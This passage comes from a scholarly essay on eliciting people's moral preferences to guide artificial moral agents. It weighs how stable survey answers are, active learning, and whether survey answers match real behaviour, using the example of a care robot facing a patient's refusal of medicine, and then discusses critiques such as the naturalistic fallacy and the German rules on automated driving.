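This limit affects how a model's score should be interpreted. If a model identifies the nurse's settled answer in a share m of cases, it matches any single answer she gives with probability 0.85m + 0.15(1 − m). A model that scores 80% therefore identifies her settled answer about 93% of the time. The 90% accuracy that Cousins and colleagues reported for kidney choices may likewise be close to the highest possible for those participants.

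Repeating a question also helps. The majority answer matches the nurse's settled answer 94% of the time if the question is asked three times, and 97% of the time if it is asked five times (own calculation).

All this assumes that everyone is equally likely to change their answer. The same average could arise if 70% of nurses never change their answer and the other 30% answer at random each time.

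| | Everyone 85% steady | 70% fully steady, 30% toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions agree | 74.5% | 85% |
| Best possible prediction of a single answer | 85% | 85% |

Nurses who answer at random have no settled answer, so asking them five times won't uncover one. The hospital should look at each nurse's results separately and let nurses answer "unsure".

### Noise or a real change of mind

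Two nurses judge the same refusal in six sessions.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse P | Accept | Call | Accept | Accept | Call | Accept |
| Nurse Q | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Call | Call |

Both nurses' answers are 67% stable. Nurse P seems to waver around "accept", but nurse Q may have changed her mind after the fourth session. If she did, using her majority answer would give the robot a view she no longer holds.

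Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such differences in a larger kidney study. They analysed answers from 404 people who had completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

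These percentages overstate how stable people's answers are. Participants who came to three sessions saw each repeated pair six times. If they had answered by tossing a coin, the more common answer to each pair would have made up 66% of their answers on average, so pure guessing would appear as 34% instability rather than 50% (own calculation).

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on two measures: how stable each participant's answers to the repeated pairs were, and how much the models fitted to that participant's sessions agreed with each other.

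| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied on fewer features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They went on using many features |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many features, and the weights kept shifting |

Researchers can't tell from choices alone why people come to rely on fewer features. They may be tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide. But people often work out what they think by making choices, so the later answers could be the more considered ones.

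The evidence that the weights shift is weaker than it seems. In the group unstable on both measures, the total shift rose strongly from session to session (correlation 0.74), but this total adds each new shift to the earlier ones, so it can only go up. Models fitted to 60 answers would also differ somewhat between sessions even if the person hadn't changed.

Models fitted to individuals made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also became more frequent over time. Independent noise would make a model equally inaccurate at every later date, so something about these people was changing, although it could have been their attention rather than their values.

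A hospital can estimate the two effects separately by repeating questions both within a session and weeks later. Suppose answers agree 74.5% of the time within a session but only 65% of the time after two weeks. If a share c of the settled answers has reversed, the later agreement is

0.745(1 − c) + 0.255c = 0.65

which gives c ≈ 0.19. About a fifth of the settled answers would have changed, and the rest of the disagreement would be noise (own example). Nurses may remember what they said an hour ago, which would make the noise look smaller and the change larger, so the repeats within a session should be well spaced.

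Even then, the hospital has to decide which answer the robot should follow. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. Nurse Q might explain that she had seen a patient collapse after missing a dose, which is a good reason to use her later answer. If she can't think of any reason, the hospital could show her both answers and ask which one she stands by.

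### Active learning

Repeating questions takes time, so a hospital may want to use active learning to ask fewer of them. Suppose it wants to know how dangerous, on a scale with 64 levels, a missed dose must be before a nurse would have the robot call the doctor. It could ask about the middle level, then the middle of whichever half her answer leaves, and so on, and find her threshold with six questions.

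The search works only if her answers are reliable. If each answer has a 15% chance of departing from her settled view, the probability that all six match it is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. After a mistake on the first question, the rest of the search covers the wrong half of the scale (own example).

Better methods don't rule out any possibility after a single answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* compared two of them with asking random questions, using simulated people who answered up to 50 questions. One method asks about the pair for which its current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks many possible sets of weights and looks for a question whose answer would narrow them down the most.

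| Simulated person | Result |
|---|---|
| Wavers when two options are close | The Bayesian method beat random questions, even with a lot of noise |
| Has weights that vary from one question to the next | Neither method had an advantage at almost any level of noise |
| Changes priorities partway, with 5 features | The Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questions |
| Changes priorities after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Both methods often did no better than random questions, or worse |
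| Follows if-then rules, while the model adds up weights | Little advantage, and sometimes none |
| Uses features that the model lacks | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |

Late changes in a person's priorities do so much damage because the method has already chosen its questions to suit the old priorities. Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, so they are as useful after the change as before it.

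These simulations involved no real people, and most of the simulated people decided by adding up weights, but the human studies still give some reason for concern. Active learning tends to choose close calls because these reveal the most about a person's weights, and Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers are least stable on those questions. The Bayesian method worked well for simulated people who wavered only on close calls, but real people whose weights shift between sessions may be more like the simulated people it couldn't help.

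If the designer expects people to change their minds early on, the program can count recent answers more heavily. It can also consider several kinds of model, such as weights and if-then rules. A hospital should still choose perhaps a fifth of its questions at random so that it can test the model's predictions on them, because the questions the program chooses are mostly unusually hard cases.

### Hypothetical and real choices

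Stable answers don't show that people would act on them. A nurse could say every week for a year that the robot should call the doctor, and still not call the doctor herself on a busy night.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* notes of a recent study that comparing surveys with real choices involves two different questions. One is whether people as a group respond similarly in both settings, and the other is whether a person's survey answers predict what that person does. Suppose 60 of 100 nurses accept a refusal in the survey and 60 accept it on the ward. The group results match, but as few as 20 of the nurses may have done what they said they would (own example). A hospital that wants one rule for all its robots mainly needs the group result, but a robot that adapts to each user needs survey answers that predict that user's choices.

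Part of the problem is that many dilemmas are strange. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* cites evidence that people are less willing to break a moral rule for a better outcome when a dilemma is implausible. It adds that nobody can tell which answers are biased, because the dilemmas have no correct answer. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the structure of the trolley problem into a more familiar setting. People's judgements in the original problem depend on the role of the person who has to decide, but this effect reversed in the familiar setting. Gold and colleagues also had people make some of the decisions for real in the laboratory, and a hospital could do something similar with low-stakes choices.

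#### Virtual reality

Virtual reality puts people inside a dilemma without endangering anyone. In *Would you do it?*, Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020) recruited 60 people at a Czech university, nearly all students, for two studies of 30. In one study, participants decided whether to divert a trolley from five people towards a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man. They answered yes or no on paper and also made the same choices in a headset, pulling the lever with a gesture. In the other study, they chose how to interrogate a bomber, his innocent wife, a second bomber and an android, with options ranging from leaving the room to torture.

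Niforatos and colleagues report that people in virtual reality made more utilitarian choices and showed stronger tendencies to spare the young and to seek retribution. They suggest that such choices could be realistic training data for AI.

The study shows that a machine could learn different values from the same people depending on how researchers present the dilemma. It doesn't show that choices made in the headset are closer to real ones, because no participant faced the dilemma in real life. It also doesn't show that the headset choices are better for a machine to copy, since a designer might reasonably want a machine to learn less about retribution.

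The label "utilitarian" may also be inaccurate here. In the trolley study, saving five people always meant pulling the lever, so people may just have been more willing to act when they had a lever in front of them. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* makes this criticism of trolley problems in general. Someone who freezes counts as refusing to sacrifice one life for five.

Niforatos and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Patil and colleagues found that people were more utilitarian in a virtual environment on a computer screen than in text, but that the order of the two mattered. Navarrete and colleagues gave 365 people a virtual trolley problem and got results similar to those of large surveys.

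Some participants also drop out of headset studies. In the driving study *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), 15 of 216 people didn't finish because they felt sick or disagreed with the set-up. The results therefore leave out people who object to choosing whom to run over, and their values may differ from those of the people who finished.

#### What the person would do and what the machine should do

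People may hold a machine to a different standard than they hold themselves. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) therefore asked participants what a self-driving car should do, and showed them the traffic from outside instead of from the driver's seat. Participants who saw 3D animations gave more importance to physical harm and people's vulnerability, and less to damage to the car, than those who saw schematic drawings. So presentation affected people's answers even when the question was about the machine. The study can't show which feature of the animations made the difference, because they added movement, colour, depth and background all at once.

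The hospital should therefore treat its ward records as a check on the survey and not as the correct answers. If nurses favour calling the doctor in the survey but seldom do so at night, they may be short of time or afraid that the doctor will be angry at being woken. The robot has neither problem, so the survey may be the better guide. But the nurses may know that most of these calls are pointless, a fact the vignettes left out. The hospital could probably find out which explanation is right by asking a few of the nurses.

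### Signs of failure and what to do about them

A reviewer should first check whether any questions were repeated. If none were, nobody can know how stable the answers are. Repeating even ten questions two weeks later would help. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) builds repeated sampling into the method, so that the result is more likely to reflect deeply held views. The table lists other warning signs.

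| Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People contradict themselves within one session | Use the majority of several answers, and offer "unsure" |
| Answers hold within a session but change over weeks | Ask what changed, and repeat the survey at intervals |
| The results give only an average for stability | Report each person's stability, and look for people who seem to be guessing |
| Swapping the options or rewording them changes the answers | Randomise the order, test several wordings, and report how far the results differ |
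| The model does no better than always predicting the most common answer | Look for missing features or thresholds, using people's own explanations |
| The model fits the answers it learned from but not new ones | Use fewer features or collect more answers |
| Questions chosen by active learning predict no better than random ones | Go back to random questions, or give recent answers more weight |
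| Many people drop out before the last session | Compare their early answers with those of the people who stayed |
| The survey disagrees with another measure or with behaviour | Interview some of the people concerned before deciding which to trust |

Dropout is also a concern in the stability studies themselves. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, 823 completed fewer than three sessions. If the people who left were less interested or less careful than those who stayed, moral judgements in general are less stable than these studies found.

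## Whether people's values can tell a machine what is right

Suppose the nurses' answers to the hospital's survey are stable, a model predicts them well, and they match what happens on the wards. The hospital then knows what its nurses think the robot should do when a patient refuses her medicine. But critics of value elicitation doubt that any survey can show whether the nurses are right.

### From what people think to what is right

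The objection has three steps.

1. Value elicitation reports what people think is right.
2. An artificial moral agent should do what is right.
3. It doesn't follow that something is right because people think it is.

If all three are true, elicitation alone can't tell a machine what to do.

Philosophers call inferring what ought to be from what is the naturalistic fallacy. Kim and colleagues give an example in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*. Nobody can conclude that dishonesty is ethical from the premise that few people are honest, because the premise only describes how people behave.

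A designer could make such an argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in people. Kim and colleagues think this premise is plainly unacceptable. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery. The designer could train the machine only on good examples, but then its ethics would come from the principles she used to choose them, and she should state and defend those principles. One robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, but it might have learned to jostle people if the people training it had chosen a crowded New York street.

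A system that satisfies people's preferences may not maximise utility in the sense utilitarians intend. In a model of people's choices, "utility" is only a number for how strongly someone prefers an option, whereas utilitarians mean something valuable in itself, such as happiness. A Moral Machine player may favour executives over homeless people out of prejudice, and satisfying that preference need not make anyone happier.

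Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality as something a crowd can estimate. They contrast moral questions with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, and anyone could check it by weighing the ox, but moral questions have no such check. Their example is discrimination against Roma, which they consider unethical even though most people in some parts of Europe support it.

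The example is convincing, but the charge can't be that moral questions have no answers, because then a majority couldn't be wrong about the Roma. A more serious problem is that averaging only helps when people's errors cancel out, and shared prejudices don't. Imagine that 101 people vote on a moral question with a right answer. If each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time (own calculation), and the votes alone don't reveal which case applies.

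These objections don't apply to a study that only describes what people think. But Talat and colleagues argue that a program stops being descriptive once it judges new cases, because "it's wrong" is a judgement about what people ought to do. By that standard, Delphi wasn't descriptive, although its makers said it was. A program would still be descriptive if it printed "60% of annotators would call this rude".

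### Replies in defence of elicitation

Designers don't have to rely on survey results alone. Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose that experts choose a survey's features and that citizens' preferences decide when the experts can't agree. On this view, all three steps of the objection are correct, but they don't count against a system in which opinion is only one input.

A vote among experts is a fair way to choose when they are divided between acceptable options, such as giving a patient one reminder or two before recording a missed dose. But experts may also be divided because they can't tell which of two options is seriously wrong, and then a vote settles the policy without giving much reason to think it right. Relying on experts also assumes that they are good judges of right and wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists' intuitions didn't differ markedly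 from other people's, though experts may still know more about the facts and the law.

Another reply is that a machine that affects the public should follow rules that people can accept or have had a say in, rather than simply do what is right. Awad and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, stress acceptance. They write that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should resolve dilemmas, the ethicists' work would be useless if citizens disagreed and refused to use the cars.

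In an invented example, ordinary cars kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars could follow either of two rules.

| | Share of drivers who switch | Deaths prevented among those who switch | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically better rule | 20% | 95% | 190 |
| More popular rule | 80% | 90% | 720 |

This is a strong reason to find out what people think. But it relies on the moral premise that saving lives matters, which no survey established. The same reasoning would also support a racist rule if enough buyers insisted on one, so acceptance can't be the only consideration.

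A different kind of reason for eliciting people's values is that it gives them a say. People in a democracy put up with laws they think mistaken, partly because they could argue and vote against them. Talat and colleagues respond that a model trained on collected judgements is "populism without democracy". It appeals to the majority but gives people no direct part in the decision and no chance to debate it. It also obscures who is accountable, because crowdworkers have no control over how the model uses their answers, and no person or company has to take responsibility for its verdicts. Elicitation therefore gives people a real say only if, unlike a web game, it is part of a decision process in which they know what their answers are for, can argue about the draft rule, and can challenge it later.

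Some defenders say designers have no better source than people's values. Awad, Anderson and colleagues note that even from an ethical perspective it isn't always clear which view is correct. If nobody can say what is right, no designer can meet the demand that a machine do what is right, and the robot still has to do something when a patient refuses. This is a fair point against critics who offer no alternative. But disagreement among philosophers doesn't make a poll correct, and the public disagrees too. Philosophers also agree on some questions. Utilitarians and Kantians both condemn slavery, for example, so a designer can be confident about some things without choosing a theory.

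The most ambitious reply is that people's carefully considered moral views can be evidence of what is right. The philosopher W. D. Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people "the data of ethics", comparable to the evidence of the senses in science. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson followed him when they trained a program on ethicists' judgements. A hospital that took this view would give its nurses the facts, the opposing arguments and time to think, and then give weight to the judgements they still held.

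Kim and colleagues reject two versions of this reply. In the first, experts' intuitions tend to match valid principles. Nobody can check that without already knowing the principles, and anyone who knew them could build them into the machine directly. In the second, thoughtful people perceive right and wrong directly. Kim and colleagues find it mysterious that right and wrong could be properties of this kind, and they don't see how to apply the theory when thoughtful people disagree.

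Kim and colleagues' demand for an independent check seems too strict. People can only check their senses by using them, but they still discover mistakes by comparing one perception with others. Kim and colleagues' own principles are also appealing partly because they condemn theft and murder, which most people were already sure were wrong. Considered judgements are therefore probably some evidence of what is right. A quick click in an online game is much weaker evidence, and reflection can also lead to mistakes, as Baum warned.

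Specialists disagree about the objection. In *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents*, Andreia Martinho and colleagues asked scholars to rank 45 statements from −5 (disagree most) to +5 (agree most), and grouped similar rankings into five perspectives.

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building in society's preferences is the wrong approach because it derives an "ought" from an "is" | −3 | +3 | −1 | +3 | −2 |
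| Machines should use society's preferences to choose in a dilemma | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

Scholars from only two perspectives endorse the objection, but scholars from every perspective rank the use of society's preferences no higher than the middle. Those who reject that use most strongly don't endorse the objection, so they presumably have other reasons.

### The German rules on age

Rule 9 of the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) prohibits distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Moral Machine players, by contrast, spared the younger side in about three quarters of decisions.

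The commission appeals first to human dignity. It cites a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would treat them as mere instruments. But the commission thinks programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced every road user's risk equally. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone.

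That comparison helps to explain why favouring the young is different from favouring the larger group (own example). Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of two, and each of the three people is equally likely to be the one standing alone. If the car chooses at random, each has a 1/2 chance of being hit. If it always hits the person standing alone, everyone's risk falls to 1/3, so all three have a reason to agree to the rule beforehand. But if the car must hit either a child or a pensioner, a rule that favours the young changes their risks from 1/2 each to 0 for the child and 1 for the pensioner. It saves no additional lives, and the pensioner has no self-interested reason to agree. A defender of the rule could say that everyone is young first, so it might benefit everybody over a whole lifetime, but it wouldn't benefit people who are already old when the cars are introduced.

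The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it reached no consensus on cases in which several lives are already in immediate danger. This probably explains why rule 9 is so vague about numbers. The commission also doubted that anyone should program such choices in advance. In its example, a car on a hillside road must either drive over a cliff or endanger children playing ahead. A human driver could decide to risk his own life, but if the choice were programmed, someone else would have made it for him, even if it were correct.

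The two sides disagree about age, but a government could follow the advice of both. The commission would prohibit cars from distinguishing between people by age, design cars to avoid dilemmas, and have an independent public agency learn from accidents. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why and deal with a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children, but they don't say that policymakers must follow the players' preferences.

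Awad, Anderson and colleagues would also use public opinion where the commission was inconclusive. One of the commission's rules is that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't, but it adds that the driver's wellbeing can't always come last. Awad, Anderson and colleagues found that the majority sided with the law in their sixteen dilemmas, and suggest that this could support saving the driver when the pedestrians in danger are crossing illegally.

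The players' preference for the young doesn't prove the commission wrong, but it does mean that rule 9 may reduce acceptance. It may also be weak evidence about whether age should count, because support for ignoring age fell sharply in the later studies, while support for ignoring gender did not. In its section on selecting victims, the commission argues against trading lives in general and doesn't discuss age separately. If age should be treated like gender, the commission should explain to the public why.

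### Principles as limits

Hybrid proposals combine ethical principles with people's values. In a simple version, principles rule out some options and elicited values decide among the rest.

The invented nurse's answers gave autonomy a weight of 3, benefit 2 and preventing harm 4. If the robot had a third option, hiding the tablet in the patient's food, it would score +2 for preventing harm because it is more certain to do so than calling the doctor. It would score −2 for autonomy because it deceives the patient.

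| Option, if the medicine prevents harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Call the doctor | 4 − 3 = +1 |
| Hide the tablet | 2 × 4 − 2 × 3 = +2 |

Using the weights alone, the robot would hide the tablet. In a brief discussion of care robots, the Ethics Commission says that patients must keep the right to decide whether to take their medication. If the hospital adopts this as a limit, the robot can't hide the tablet and, based on the weights, calls the doctor instead. The limit makes no difference with a painkiller, because hiding the painkiller scores 2 × 2 − 2 × 3 = −2 and accepting the refusal scores +1.

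Kim and colleagues object that such limits narrow the problem without solving it, because a machine that learns moral norms from people within the limits is still inferring what is right from what people think. This objection is much weaker if the limits exclude everything wrong. The remaining options are then all permissible, and the designer need only assume that the people affected should choose among them. In practice, nobody can be sure that the list of limits is complete. For example, a hospital might not prohibit a robot from hiding tablets because nobody had foreseen that it might.

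In Kim and colleagues' hybrid approach, principles state conditions that an action must meet, and observation shows whether it meets them. One condition is that the reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose an ambulance uses its siren on every trip, emergency or not, to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this and drivers began to ignore sirens, the siren would no longer save time, so the plan would fail this condition. A survey of drivers can help establish whether they would ignore the sirens.

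Hiding tablets in patients' food seems to fail in the same way (own example). If robots did this whenever a patient refused a tablet, patients would stop trusting their food and the trick would no longer work. The hospital would therefore ask patients whether they would still eat what the robot brought them, rather than whether they approve of hiding tablets.

The other two conditions are that an action respects people's autonomy and that it creates at least as much expected utility as any other ethical option. Sometimes people's opinions play no role. If a pedestrian runs in front of a car that another car is following closely, braking might cause a collision, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. By Kim and colleagues' reasoning, the driver must brake, so there is little point in asking other drivers what they think.

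This method avoids deriving what is right from people's opinions, but the result can depend on how the designer describes the reasons for an action. A robot that hid tablets only from patients too confused to notice could keep doing so indefinitely, so the test that ruled out the siren might allow it. The autonomy condition might still forbid it, depending on what the patient intends. Kim and colleagues also don't try to defend their principles in detail, so a designer who rejects those principles has little reason to accept the results.

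Someone also has to choose the limits. The transport minister appointed the 14 members of the German commission. They included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of the German motorists' club and the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations. None was listed as holding a position in a pedestrians' or cyclists' organisation.

If the public chooses the limits instead, the original objection applies again, because a majority could vote to allow hidden tablets. A hospital could start from limits already established in law and medical ethics, publish its reasons, and let patients and staff point out mistakes, although this wouldn't prove that the limits are right.

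### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, raise an objection that doesn't depend on where a machine gets its values. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without a person's input at the time, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. Supporters say that such robots are inevitable, that they would prevent harm and immoral use, that the public would trust them, and that they would reason better than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find these reasons inadequate. They want a moratorium on selling such robots and think it is up to supporters to find better reasons.

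Talat and colleagues also note that seat belts protect people without understanding ethics. They prefer machines that help people make moral decisions over machines that make those decisions themselves.

Unlike a seat belt, a care robot has to choose between protecting someone and respecting her wishes whenever a patient refuses a drug that would prevent harm. If it does nothing, it has in effect accepted her refusal. A designer who tries to make it safe by having it always call the doctor has also made a moral choice, by putting the patient's protection ahead of her autonomy. So even if the robot follows one fixed rule, someone has to decide whose values that rule should reflect, and the nurses' answers can help.

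This reply doesn't show that the robot should do its own moral reasoning. The hospital could write the rule in advance and have the robot fetch a person whenever the rule doesn't apply. The scholars in Martinho and colleagues' survey were similarly divided. Scholars from all five perspectives rejected the claim that safety features, codes of conduct and limits on where machines operate are enough to stop them from hurting people. But those from two perspectives agreed that we need safe, law-abiding machines rather than full ethical agents.

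### Whether dilemmas are the wrong tool

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks for moral machines, though not to the machines themselves. A benchmark combines a dataset with a measure of how well a program performs on it. In image recognition, the dataset records what each picture shows, so a score of 85% means the program identified 85% of the pictures correctly. If the dataset records people's answers to dilemmas, the same score means only that the program gave the usual answer 85% of the time. LaCroix argues that researchers who call this ethical performance are using survey data in place of moral facts. A car that spared the young would score well against the Moral Machine's results while breaking rule 9.

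He also thinks such benchmarks rest on a misunderstanding of what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion and the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm a person intends from harm she only foresees. Philosophers compare cases like these to test principles, and they have no agreed list of correct answers.

The Moral Machine illustrates how easily a description of people's values turns into a prescription for machines. According to LaCroix, Edmond Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive, but a month after the results appeared, three of the researchers published a proposal to automate decisions with the same data. A preprint of that proposal dates from 2017, before the results came out, so some members of the team evidently had both aims all along.

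LaCroix's argument succeeds against benchmarks that present agreement with people as ethical performance. Researchers could fix much of the problem by calling the score "agreement". The argument is much weaker against using dilemmas to elicit values, because researchers can ask what people think without treating the answers as correct. LaCroix accepts that some uses of dilemmas in machine ethics are appropriate.

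Dilemmas can also be a fair test when someone has settled the answer on other grounds. A hospital that prohibits hiding tablets could give its robot simulated cases in which hiding one would prevent serious harm, and count how often the robot hides the tablet. One scholar in Martinho and colleagues' survey drew a similar distinction, writing that designers should consider society's preferences when they create moral machines but shouldn't test the machines against those preferences.
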